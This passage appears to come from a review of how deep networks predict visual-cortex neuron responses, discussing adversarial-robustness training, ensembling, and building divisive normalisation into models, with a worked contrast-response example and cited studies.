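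Training for adversarial robustness was more promising. It exposes a network to small image changes designed to make it misclassify, and teaches it to resist them. The five networks that best predicted V4 responses to synthetic images were all trained this way. Training with moderate changes worked better than training with very small or very large ones. Deeper networks also did better, particularly those with 50 layers compared with those with 18. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the score on synthetic images by only 1.6%, which suggests that the networks share most of their errors.

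The third remedy is to build known operations into the network. Suppose a neuron's response to contrast $c$ is $20c^2/(c^2+0.04)$, a standard form of divisive normalisation in which the response levels off as contrast rises. The neuron fires 10 spikes per second at a contrast of 0.2, 16 at 0.4 and 19 at full contrast. A network without normalisation, trained only on contrasts up to 0.4, predicts 34 at full contrast if it extrapolates in a straight line from the responses at 0.2 and 0.4. A model with the normalisation formula built in has only two parameters, which can be estimated from the low-contrast responses, and it predicts the full-contrast response correctly.

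The advantage depends on choosing the right formula. Cadena and colleagues describe the main difficulty as learning the normalisation pool, the set of filters whose activity divides a neuron's response, because earlier work had estimated it only with simple stimuli such as gratings. Normalisation improved the subunit model of V1 on the same mixture of images that the model had learned from, so the gain is not evidence of better extrapolation. The photoreceptor layer of Idrees and colleagues is better evidence, because they tested it on changes in lighting where the ordinary network had failed.
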